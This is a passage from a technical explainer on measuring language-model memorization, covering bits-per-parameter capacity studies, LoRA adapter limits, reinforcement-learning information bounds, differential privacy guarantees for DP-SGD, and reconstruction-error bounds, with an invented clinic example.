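Across 16 models of different depths and widths, capacity in bf16 ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter, with a mean of 3.51. Morris and colleagues give an overall figure of about 3.6. None of the models in these experiments had more than 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of at least 400.

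When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment in fp32, a 32-bit format, the files were twice as large, but the models memorized only 9% more, a mean of 3.83 bits per parameter.

### Other estimates of bits per parameter

An older figure, 2 bits per parameter, comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These facts and a random pronoun carry about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They used how accurately a trained model reproduced the facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it had to be storing.

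Models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, but only 1 bit per parameter after 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token in front of the useful text, comparable to a website's name at the top of its pages, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the weights of trained models to fewer bits. With 8-bit weights (int8), the models still held 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of the theoretical limit, but with 4-bit weights (int4) they held only 0.7. Rounding a model to int4 before release may therefore remove some of what it memorized, although one cannot tell from this average which facts were lost.

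Two studies from 2026 report lower figures. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits, showing some far more often than others. They counted a sequence as 100 memorized bits once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly. This can overstate memorization, because correcting a prediction with 10 errors in unknown places still takes about 44 bits. It can also understate it, because a sequence just below the threshold counts as zero.

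In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small models to give a random label for each four-token input. Only the label counts, so each example carries about 7 bits instead of 704. The model must also use some of its weights to tell the inputs apart, which probably explains part of the difference.

| Source | What the model memorizes | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
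|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of 64 tokens | The drop in codelength over all tokens | 3.51 in bf16, 3.83 in fp32 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | The fewest bits that allow the observed accuracy | 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences, shown with unequal frequency | 100 bits for each sequence with 90% of its digits right | 0.5 to 1 |
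| Song and Ye | One random label per input | The drop in codelength of the label | 0.785 |

Researchers also use these figures to estimate model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) assumes a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and estimates unpublished parameter counts from the facts that models can recall.

### The capacity of LoRA adapters

Developers often adapt a trained model by training a small set of new weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original weights unchanged. They can then share the adapter as a separate file. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

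*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token experiment with adapters. The table below gives the results for a base model with 2.2 million parameters, after 256,000 training steps. Attention layers combine information from different positions in a text, while MLP layers process each position separately.

| What the researchers trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
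|---|---|---|
| All of the model's own weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

The three adapters with about 37,000 parameters differ in capacity by up to 50%, so an evaluator can't infer an adapter's capacity from its parameter count alone. The gap was larger on the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, where capacity was 2.27 bits per parameter for an MLP adapter and 0.53 for an attention adapter of similar size. Tan and colleagues note that an MLP adapter changes the model's computation at a position directly, whereas an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions.

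The base model also affects how much an adapter can store. An adapter on a base model with random, untrained weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's outputs were so weak that no adapter could raise the probability of any token above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that scaled the outputs, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on a trained base model, so it did not need a trained model's features to store data.

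### Measured capacity is a lower bound

All of these experiments measure how much a model stored in a particular training run. Morris and colleagues point out that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, may not find the best possible settings, so the true capacity could be higher. Longer training raises the measured amount. Tan and colleagues' adapters stored 14% to 34% less after 16,000 steps than after 256,000, and at the end they were still gaining 2% to 7% with each doubling of the training time.

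The counting method can also miss information. Because a base model is trained on ordinary text, it assigns random sequences a codelength well above 704 bits, about 1,068 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The method counts memorized bits only after an adapter has removed this excess. On datasets much larger than the adapters could hold, some runs ended with a measured capacity of zero because every sequence remained above 704 bits.

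Codelengths also don't measure data deliberately hidden in the weights. An employee could write a stolen file into the least significant bits of a model's weights, where it would hardly change the predictions, and anyone who knew where to look could recover it. Only the size of the weights file limits how much could be hidden this way. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter describes ordinary training, so it is not a guaranteed upper limit.

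Capacity may not be proportional to the number of parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies found a linear relationship because their models were trained too briefly and tuned too little. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a model could recall perfectly grew exponentially with its width (the length of the vectors it computes with).

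This result is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter. Each model also has an embedding table with one vector for every entity and relation, and in these experiments the table grows with the number of facts. If the number of entities is proportional to the number of facts N, the information in the facts and the size of the table both grow roughly as N × log N, so the number of bits per parameter, counting the table, stays about the same.

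Basareh and colleagues also cite a theorem that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. This cannot hold for large N if each parameter has a fixed number of bits. A million arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so 1,000 parameters could store them only if each parameter had about 1,000 bits.

### One document among trillions of tokens

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 28.8 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.002 bits per token. This figure is an average, so a developer can't use it to show a regulator that the model has not memorized any particular document.

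A small average share of capacity per document does not rule out storing one document in full, because a model need not divide its capacity equally. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of adapters by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that typical training text takes about 1 bit per token to encode. At that rate, a document of 6,000 tokens, or roughly ten pages, would take 6,000 bits. Its equal share of the model's capacity is about 12 bits, but storing it in full would use only a five-millionth of the total. The same model has room for 1.4 billion six-digit cabinet codes.

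The average does limit the chance that the model holds all of a randomly chosen document. At 1 bit per token, the training set would take 15 trillion bits, so the model could hold at most 0.2% of it. If all documents have the same length, the chance is also at most 0.2%. With the guaranteed limit of 16 bits per parameter instead of the measured 3.6, it is at most 0.9%.

Documents that worry regulators are not a random sample, however. A leaked list of passwords may appear on hundreds of websites, and the models in Nguyen and colleagues' study memorized the most frequent sequences first. Rare documents can also be memorized. After training on one set of random sequences, the largest one-layer model in that study, with 57 million parameters, memorized some sequences from a new set after seeing them once. Nguyen and colleagues call this effect meta-memorization, because a model that has already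 memorized some material memorizes new material faster.

### Where the limits matter in practice

A storage limit is useful when it is smaller than the amount of sensitive data. Suppose a hospital trains an adapter on a million patient letters that carry 1,000 bits each, or a billion bits in total. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters and can hold about 80 million bits. The adapter could then hold at most 8% of the letters' content, which is enough for 80,000 complete letters. The hospital could rule out that the adapter contains the whole archive, but not that it contains a particular patient's letter.

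For a small dataset, the data sets a tighter upper limit than the weights do. *LoRA Without Regret* notes that memorizing a dataset takes at most as many bits as the total log-loss, in bits, during the first pass through it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) starts from a similar total, the codelength of the dataset when the model encodes it while learning from it, and subtracts the codelength under the final model. The difference measures the predictive information that training has put into the weights, including general patterns as well as memorized text. *Bits That Count* reports that capacity limits estimated this way predict when LoRA will perform worse than training all the weights.

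#### Short updates

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *In-Cell Learning* that an m-bit update to a model's weights, such as an adapter, can carry at most m bits about the data used to produce it. This limit can be far above what training stores. For one model with 1.7 billion parameters, the limit was about 5.6 billion bits, roughly a million times the amount of knowledge the model absorbed.

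A developer can lower the limit by compressing the update before releasing it. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) looked for the smallest file that preserved 90% of an adapter's improvement on unseen test data. For the same mathematics dataset, this took 0.41 bits per adapter parameter on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At 0.41 bits, an adapter with 40 million parameters shrinks from 80 megabytes in bf16 to about 2 megabytes, or 16 million bits. The compressed size is a guaranteed limit on how much the file can reveal, but the adapter's improvement on test data does not show whether the file still contains a particular patient's letter.

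The most extreme example is *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which trained just 13 parameters on top of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 7,500 school mathematics problems. This raised the model's accuracy on similar problems from 76% to 91%. In bf16, the 13 parameters take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, which is far too little to contain the problems.

Such limits apply only to the update. If the base model was already trained on the sensitive data, a short update may be enough to make that data easier to extract. The limits also require the rest of the method to be independent of the data. In the 13-parameter experiment, fixed random matrices spread the 13 numbers over the whole model. A developer who chose those matrices after looking at the data could pass on additional information through the choice.

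#### Reinforcement learning with one-bit rewards

The 13-parameter result depended on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. With supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce written answers, an update of the same size reached only 83%. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* suggests that in supervised training a model has to absorb every detail of the written answers, whereas a reward of 0 or 1 provides at most one bit per attempt.

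*LoRA Without Regret* makes this argument precise for policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. Each update is the product of two parts:

- The first is a direction, which depends on the answer the model wrote. Given the model and everything that happened earlier in training, it carries no information about how the program assigns rewards.
- The second is a single number, the advantage, which depends on the reward. If it can take only two values, it carries at most one bit.

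By the data-processing inequality, the update can therefore contain at most one bit of information about the reward rule. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so it could learn at most about 320,000 bits from training. Even a rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million parameters, which can store about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. At one bit per answer, the limit for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million answers, is 5.3 million bits.

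For a secret that the model is unlikely to guess, the limit is much lower. If the answer is a random six-digit code, a blind guess succeeds one time in a million, and its reward carries about 0.00002 bits on average. Thirty-two guesses yield less than a thousandth of a bit in total, whereas supervised training on the same record presents all 19.9 bits of the code directly.

The limit covers only what the model learns through the rewards. The calculation treats the prompts as already known, so the one-bit limit does not apply to a patient's name in a prompt, even though the direction of the update may depend on that name. A model can also absorb much more from each attempt under other reinforcement learning methods, such as those that train it to predict what it will observe.

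Reinforcement learning can also strengthen answers that the model already tends to produce. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on 2,000 addition problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, a policy-gradient method. The two versions reached about the same accuracy. After subtracting the results of control adapters trained on other problems, the researchers found about 193 bits specific to the training examples in the supervised version and about 57 in the GRPO version. In a second task, GRPO stored none of the random secrets that the researchers had planted, because the model rarely or never produced them.

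None of these limits offers much protection when a developer trains all the weights of a large model on complete sensitive records. To guarantee that the model retains little about each record, the developer has to restrict how much a single record can influence the weights during training.

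## Upper limits from training with noise

Differential privacy is the usual way to state such a restriction. Training is ε-differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible weights, this means:

P(weights in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(weights in S, given D′)

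If ε is 0, the record has no effect on the weights. If ε is 0.1, it can raise a probability by up to about 11%, and if ε is 8, by a factor of almost 3,000. "Changing" a record means replacing its content in one version of the definition, and adding or removing the whole record in another. For the clinic's cabinet code, the first version compares training runs whose data differ only in the six digits. These runs are the rows of the channel table, so the guarantee limits the ratio between any two entries in the same column.

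### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually train models by stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. For each small batch of records, they compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to move the weights so that the model's loss on those records falls fastest. Abadi and colleagues established the private version, DP-SGD, in 2016. Each step works as follows:

- Pick a batch at random, so that each record has the same small chance of entering it.
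- Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
- Add up the clipped gradients, and add random Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum. The standard deviation of the noise is σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
- Move the weights in the resulting direction.

Clipping ensures that no record can shift the sum by more than C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. The random batches also help, because an observer does not know which steps used a given record. A calculation called privacy accounting then combines all the steps into one value of ε for the whole run.

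In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) trained a network this way to label celebrity photos as male or female. Training took 4,400 steps, and each photo had a 2.3% chance of entering each batch. A noise multiplier of 1.15 gave a total ε of 8, and a multiplier of 5.84 gave a total ε of 1. Accuracy was 97.1% without noise, 95.7% at ε = 8 and 92.3% at ε = 1.

### From ε to the chance of a right guess

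Suppose that a secret has v equally likely values, and that an observer uses the weights to make one guess. A limit on the chance of success follows directly from the definition:

- Take two possible codes, a and b. If the observer guesses a with some probability when a is the true code, the observer must also guess a with at least e^−ε times that probability when b is the true code.
- Now let b be the true code, and add up the probabilities of all the guesses the observer might make. The right guess contributes the chance of success for b. Each of the v − 1 wrong guesses contributes at least e^−ε times the chance of success for that other code. The total is at most 1.
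- Average this over all choices of b. If p is the average chance of success, then p + (v − 1) × e^−ε × p ≤ 1.

Solving for p gives the limit:

p ≤ e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε)

The min-entropy leakage is then at most log₂ of the product of v and this probability. In *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) proved the limit by a different route, using symmetries between neighboring databases. They also showed that some mechanisms reach the limit, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. In one of their examples, with six possible answers and e^ε = 2, the mechanism gives the true answer with probability 2/7 and each of the other five with probability 1/7.

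For the cabinet code, v is one million:

| ε | Highest possible chance of guessing the code | Highest possible min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.0003% | 1.4 bits |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 2.9 bits |
| 8 | 0.3% | 11.5 bits |
| 10 | 2.2% | 14.4 bits |
| 14 | 55% | 19.1 bits |

While e^ε is much smaller than v, each unit of ε allows another 1.44 bits. The limit reaches 50% when ε is about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. Because the uniform prior gives the largest min-entropy leakage, the last column is also an upper limit on the logarithm of Bayes capacity. This limit therefore holds for every prior and every non-negative gain function.

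The same ε gives much less protection to a secret with few possible values. If a medical record contains only a yes-or-no test result, ε = 8 allows an observer to guess it correctly 99.97% of the time. The leakage is at most 1 bit, which is the entire secret. Bourne and Allison follow a common classification that calls an ε of up to 1 strong and one between 1 and 10 reasonable, but these labels mean little until the evaluator has specified the secret.

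For a whole dataset of independent records, Alvim and colleagues multiply the limit for one record by the number of records. At ε = 8, the codes of 1,000 clinics could leak about 11,500 of their 19,900 bits. Like the earlier sum, this figure measures the rise in the chance of guessing all 1,000 codes at once, from 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ to about 10⁻²⁵²⁷.

#### The role of δ

DP-SGD cannot satisfy the definition exactly, because very rare values of Gaussian noise can favor one dataset over another by an unlimited factor. Developers therefore use an approximate version, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. To adapt the limit, compare every training run with a run in which the true code is b. The chance of correctly guessing a code a is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing a in the run with b, plus δ. The chances of the different guesses in that run add up to at most 1,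 so averaging over all values of a gives:

p ≤ e^ε / v + δ

This also holds if the guarantee concerns adding or removing a record, in which case the comparison is with a training run that excluded the clinic's record.

With δ = 0.00001, the limit for the cabinet code at ε = 8 is still 0.3%. For a random 64-bit password, though, e^ε / v is negligible and δ determines the limit. An observer may have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the password. This corresponds to a min-entropy leakage of 47 bits, because leakage is measured relative to a blind guess, which almost never succeeds.

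A nonzero δ can permit complete disclosure. The model that stores the cabinet code one time in ten satisfies the approximate definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1. A program that publishes one randomly chosen record out of n satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. A guarantee with δ near 1/n could therefore apply to a system that always exposes someone's record, so developers should choose a much smaller δ.

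### Low leakage does not imply differential privacy

A limit on min-entropy leakage does not imply a limit on ε. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, explain that min-entropy leakage averages over outputs, so a very unlikely output hardly affects it. Differential privacy without δ applies to each output separately. If an output has a tiny probability under one secret and zero probability under another, no finite ε is large enough. For example, a model that stores the cabinet code in one training run out of a billion has a Bayes capacity of 0.0014 bits, but an observer who sees the stored code can rule out every other value.

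A mechanism can break the differential privacy guarantee while revealing very little about the secret. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) includes the example of a mechanism that rarely gives the true answer and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. An extreme version would never give the true answer. If the secret is one of a million codes, someone who sees the output can rule out only the printed code, and the leakage is about a millionth of a bit. Yet ε is infinite, because the probability of printing a given code is zero if that code is the secret and positive if it is not.

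An evaluator can convert a differential privacy guarantee into a limit on leakage, but cannot use a small average leakage to guarantee that no output will expose anyone. Whether that matters depends on how willing the developer is to accept rare failures, which also guides the choice of δ.

### Bayes capacity of noisy gradients

Clipping and noise have known formulas, so researchers can calculate the Bayes capacity of a training step, which they cannot do for a whole ordinary training run. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2025) calculates this capacity for federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only gradients to a central server. The server can sometimes reconstruct images from the gradients they produced.

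Their channel runs from a participant's batch of images to the noisy gradient that the server receives. Everything before the noise is a fixed calculation. If that calculation can produce every gradient the noise step accepts, the capacity of the whole channel equals that of the noise step alone. They compared two kinds of noise:

- Gaussian noise changes every entry of the gradient independently.
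- Von Mises-Fisher noise first scales the gradient to length 1 and then turns it in a random direction. A parameter κ controls how close the result stays to the original, with larger values meaning less noise.

Since a noisy gradient can take a continuous range of values, the sum of column maxima becomes an integral of the highest probability density at each point. For von Mises-Fisher noise, the highest density is the same everywhere, so the capacity is that density times the surface area of the sphere on which the gradients lie. With p parameters, the formula is:

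Bayes capacity = 2 × κ^(p/2 − 1) × e^κ / (Γ(p/2) × 2^(p/2) × I(κ))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and I is the modified Bessel function of order p/2 − 1. For the 13,700-parameter network in the paper's experiments, the formula gives about 108 bits at κ = 75 and 708 bits at κ = 500. Both figures are for the whole batch, treated as one secret.

The researchers trained this network on two collections of small grayscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), in batches of 128. They then ran an existing attack, Inverting Gradients, which adjusts made-up images until their gradient points in the same direction as the observed one. The table shows the mean squared error of the reconstructed images, so higher values mean better protection:

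| Treatment of the gradient | Reported ε | Error on MNIST | Error on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.37 | 0.41 |
| Clipping only | none | 2.64 | 1.73 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.49 | 3.92 | 2.50 |
| Von Mises-Fisher noise | 0.49 | 4.40 | 2.95 |
| Gaussian noise | 173 | 2.82 | 1.83 |
| Von Mises-Fisher noise | 173 | 4.31 | 2.88 |

At the same ε, the two kinds of noise gave different protection, and the gap was largest when ε was high. When Biswas and colleagues plotted the errors against Bayes capacity, settings with similar capacities had similar errors, regardless of the kind of noise. They conclude that capacity predicts reconstruction better than ε does.

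The evidence supports this for comparisons between different kinds of noise. Among the Gaussian settings, a higher ε also went with more accurate reconstruction, so a developer choosing only the amount of Gaussian noise may learn little from the capacity. The experiments used one attack, one small network and an observer who sees a single gradient. Biswas and colleagues caution that a mechanism with a lower capacity can still be worse against a particular attack.

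The match in ε also looks imprecise. The calculation for von Mises-Fisher noise counts only three noisy steps, one for each pass through the data, but each pass through 60,000 images in batches of 128 takes 469 steps. The true ε is therefore probably higher than the reported one. Matching ε correctly would require more von Mises-Fisher noise, which would be unlikely to remove the difference in protection.

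Protection also reduced accuracy. At a reported ε of 0.49, the network classified 87% of MNIST digits correctly with Gaussian noise but only 33% with von Mises-Fisher noise. Biswas and colleagues report that von Mises-Fisher noise still protected better than Gaussian noise at equal accuracy.

### Reconstruction robustness

Bayes capacity is based on exact guesses, but an approximate copy of a face can be just as harmful as an exact one. *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have no agreed measure of when two images are similar enough.

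In 2022, Balle and colleagues proposed reconstruction robustness, in which the evaluator chooses a measure of error and a threshold, and an attack succeeds if its error is below the threshold. Let κ now be the best chance of success without the model. If training is ε-differentially private, the chance of success with the model is at most κ × e^ε. The proof is the earlier argument with κ in place of 1/v. The limit applies even to an informed adversary, who has every training record except the target.

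In 2023, Hayes and colleagues obtained tighter limits for DP-SGD by working with the noise directly instead of going through ε. They consider every set of outputs that has a probability of at most κ when the target record is left out of training, and calculate the highest probability any such set can have when the record is included. Suppose training consists of one step on all the data with a noise multiplier of 1, and the attacker has narrowed the target down to ten equally likely candidates, so κ = 0.1. The guarantee for this step is ε = 4.4 with δ = 0.00001, which on its own allows the attacker to be right about 99% of the time. The direct calculation gives a limit of 39%. Much of the apparent danger at moderate values of ε can therefore come from summarizing the noise as ε and δ.

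The evaluator has to supply κ to use these limits. This is easy for a random code but hard for a face, where it means estimating how often the best guess from general information about faces would be close enough.

### From bits to unavoidable error

Bourne and Allison replace the success threshold with the average error of the reconstruction. Their method starts with γ, the mutual information, in bits, between one training record and all the weights the model had during training, for an observer who has every other record.

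For each training step, the calculation compares two distributions of a single number. Without the record, the number is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With the record, the mean is instead 1 with probability q, the chance that the record enters the batch. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, limits what the step can reveal. Adding up the divergences over all steps gives an upper limit on γ. If every step uses all the data, each one adds 0.72/σ² bits. The calculation does not depend on the size of the network, so a developer can do it before training starts.

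The next part uses rate-distortion theory, which describes how accurately a given number of bits can represent something. A reconstruction made from the weights contains at most γ bits about the record, and no reconstruction with so little information can have an average error below a certain level:

mean squared error ≥ m / (2πe) × 2^(2(h − γ)/m)

Here m is the number of coordinates that describe the record, and h is its differential entropy, the entropy for continuous quantities. Bourne and Allison add a little noise in the analysis so that h is well defined, then subtract its effect from the result. If the coordinates are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, the formula simplifies, and the smallest possible error is 2^(−γ/m) times the error from always guessing the average record. One bit about a single number can therefore halve the error, while 1.8 bits about 16 numbers can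 reduce it by at most 7.5%.

The table below gives the results for the celebrity photos. An error of 1 means the attacker does no better than guessing the average, and an error of 0 would mean a perfect copy. The perceptual error uses features from a network whose image comparisons resemble people's.

| ε | Most bits revealed about one photo | Lower limit on pixel error | Lower limit on perceptual error | Accuracy of the trained network |
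|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 92.3% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 95.7% |
| 16 | 5.1 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 96.1% |
| 32 | 13.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 96.7% |
| 64 | 33.2 | 0 | 0 | 96.3% |

The limits still give some protection at ε = 16, which is usually classified as weak, but at ε = 64 they no longer rule out a perfect copy.

Real attacks were much less accurate than the limits allow. Bourne and Allison attacked a deliberately vulnerable model whose gradient, before clipping and noise, is the training image itself. With a leakage of 8 bits in a single step, the attack on the celebrity photos had a pixel error of 0.77, while the limit allowed an error as low as 0.37. With 72 bits, the limit allowed an error of 0, but the attack's error was still 0.71.

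Most of the identifiable gap comes from a shortcut in the calculation. Nobody can reliably estimate the entropy of a whole photo from a limited sample, so the researchers divide each photo into small blocks of coordinates and assume that all γ bits could be about any one block. The bits that DP-SGD reveals are also less useful to an attacker than they could be. An attacker given an 8-bit number identifying the closest of 256 typical images could reconstruct an MNIST digit with an error of 0.69, compared with 0.85 from eight bits leaked through one step of DP-SGD.

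The limit applies to the average over all records. When the leakage was at most 0.72 bits, between 9% and 40% of individual targets had errors below the limit.

A limit on average error is also the wrong measure for the cabinet code, because a numerically close code does not open the cabinet. The 1.8-bit limit on mutual information helps little, because it would still allow training to store the whole code in 9% of runs. The ε of 8 for the same training schedule limits the chance of guessing the code correctly to 0.3%. An evaluator should therefore use the limit from ε for passwords and codes, and the rate-distortion limit for photos and other records where partial recovery is harmful.

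### Fisher information

An older approach, which Hannun and colleagues applied to machine learning in 2021, uses Fisher information. This measures how strongly the distribution of outputs responds to a tiny change in the record. If the response is weak, many similar records could have produced the same model. The Cramér-Rao inequality converts the Fisher information into a lower limit on reconstruction error.

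The inequality in its usual form applies only to unbiased attacks, whose reconstructions of each record would be right on average over repeated training. A realistic attacker uses general knowledge about what records look like, which introduces bias but often reduces the error. Bourne and Allison note that Guo and colleagues, in one experiment, treated a mean squared error of 1 as perfect privacy for images with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker who never looks at the model can guess medium gray for every pixel and get an error of at most 0.25. A large Fisher-information limit may therefore rule out only attacks that nobody would use.

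### Duplicates and the unit of privacy

A guarantee for one record does not cover a secret that appears in several. If the same cabinet code is in seven records, changing it means changing all seven, so the factor e^ε applies seven times. An ε of 2 becomes 14, and an observer might then guess the code correctly more than half the time. Removing duplicates helps, but a developer can easily miss the same code in two differently worded emails.

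The developer also decides what counts as a record, such as a passage of fixed length, a document or everything one person wrote. For the same ε, a patient with a 50-page medical file gets much less protection if each record is a passage than if it is a patient's whole file. Even a guarantee for whole files does not stop an observer from learning about one patient through other people's records. If a relative's file mentions an inherited disease, the model can reveal that a patient is at risk even if the patient's own file was never in the training data. Alvim and colleagues recall that Cynthia Dwork, who introduced differential privacy, proved that no useful database can prevent all such inferences.

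The usual value of ε also assumes an observer who sees the weights after every step. This is realistic for the server in federated learning, but it overstates what someone can learn from the final model alone. The reported ε can also be too low, because it usually leaves out tuning runs. Developers often train many versions to find good settings, and if the results influence what they release, each run can reveal something about the data. Bourne and Allison follow the usual practice of counting only the final run, but note that a strict calculation would add the others.

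### Language models trained with differential privacy

Few developers have trained a language model in this way from the start. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same data mixture as the company's Gemma 2 models. At its release, it was the largest openly available model of its kind. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) cites it along with work on private language models for Gboard, Google's keyboard app.

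VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, and its unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the cabinet code appeared in exactly one of these sequences, someone with the weights would have at most about a 7 in a million chance of guessing it, compared with 1 in a million without the model. Google splits long documents into several sequences, so this limit may not apply to a code that a document repeats.

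A less compute-intensive alternative is to start with a model trained without noise and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. As *VaultGemma* points out, the model may already have memorized personal information during its original training, and private fine-tuning does not erase it.

The OPT, Llama and Qwen models in the earlier examples have no such guarantee for their original training data. Ordinary training also involves random choices, but these are not calibrated to hide a record. If an observer knows the starting weights and the order of the documents, and the rest of the computation is exactly repeatable, each possible cabinet code leads to one set of weights. A million codes could then produce a million different models, and the Bayes capacity would be the full 19.9 bits.

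## Counting memorized bits in ordinary text

Even without such a guarantee, an evaluator can measure how much a trained model retains about one passage. The evaluator needs the passage, access to token probabilities, and a reference model that represents what someone could predict without having seen the passage. The number of memorized bits is the passage's codelength under the reference model minus its codelength under the tested model, with both models given the same preceding text.

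Most software reports natural logarithms, which the evaluator divides by 0.693 to get bits. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) point out in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* that comparing two models token by token requires both to split the text into the same tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose that the clinic's records also contain the sentence "The spare key is inside the blue kettle". In this invented example, each word is one token:

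| Token | Probability under the reference | Probability under the tested model | Reference codelength | Tested codelength | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 1/32 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| spare | 1/4,096 | 1/1,024 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| key | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| is | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| inside | 1/32 | 1/4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| the | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| blue | 1/256 | 1/2 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
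| kettle | 1/4,096 | 1/2 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Whole sentence | | | 46 | 24 | 22 |

The tested model has memorized 22 bits about the sentence, and 18 of them come from the last two words. If the secret is the hiding place, only those 18 bits matter. Given the first six words, the tested model produces "blue kettle" one time in four, while the reference model does so about one time in a million.

Savings in real text are also uneven. Zhang, Shang and Li compared target and reference models in twelve combinations of model and dataset. The 10% of token positions with the largest savings accounted for 30% to 89% of all positive savings.

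A 22-bit saving is weaker evidence of memorization in this sentence than in a random code. A random code would almost never show such a large saving by luck, but the same holds for a sentence only if it is a random draw from the reference model's own distribution. People do not write about keys and kettles by sampling from a language model, so the saving could also mean that the tested model is better at predicting household notes.

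### The definition of unintended memorization

Morris and colleagues start from entropies. If X is the training data, Θ the reference and Θ̂ the tested model, then:

unintended memorization = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

The first term is the uncertainty about the data that remains for someone who has the reference model. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has both models. Generalization is the rest of the mutual information between the data and the tested model.

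For a single passage x, they replace each entropy with the length of the shortest program that outputs x using the same models, and estimate these lengths with codelengths. With r(x) for the probability under the reference and q(x) for the probability under the tested model, the estimate is:

memorized bits = −log₂ r(x) + log₂ max(q(x), r(x))

The formula takes a maximum because a program with access to both models can use whichever one predicts the passage better. It gives the difference used in the worked example if the tested model does better, and zero if it does worse.

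A codelength reflects only one way of using the model. The tested model may assign high probability to "blue kettle" only when the clinic's letterhead comes first. A program could supply the letterhead and recover the hiding place using few bits, but an evaluator who scores the sentence alone would miss this memorization. A low count is therefore weak evidence that the model does not hold the passage.

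#### Adding up passages

Morris and colleagues prove that if the passages are independent, their individual amounts of unintended memorization add up to no more than the amount for the whole dataset.

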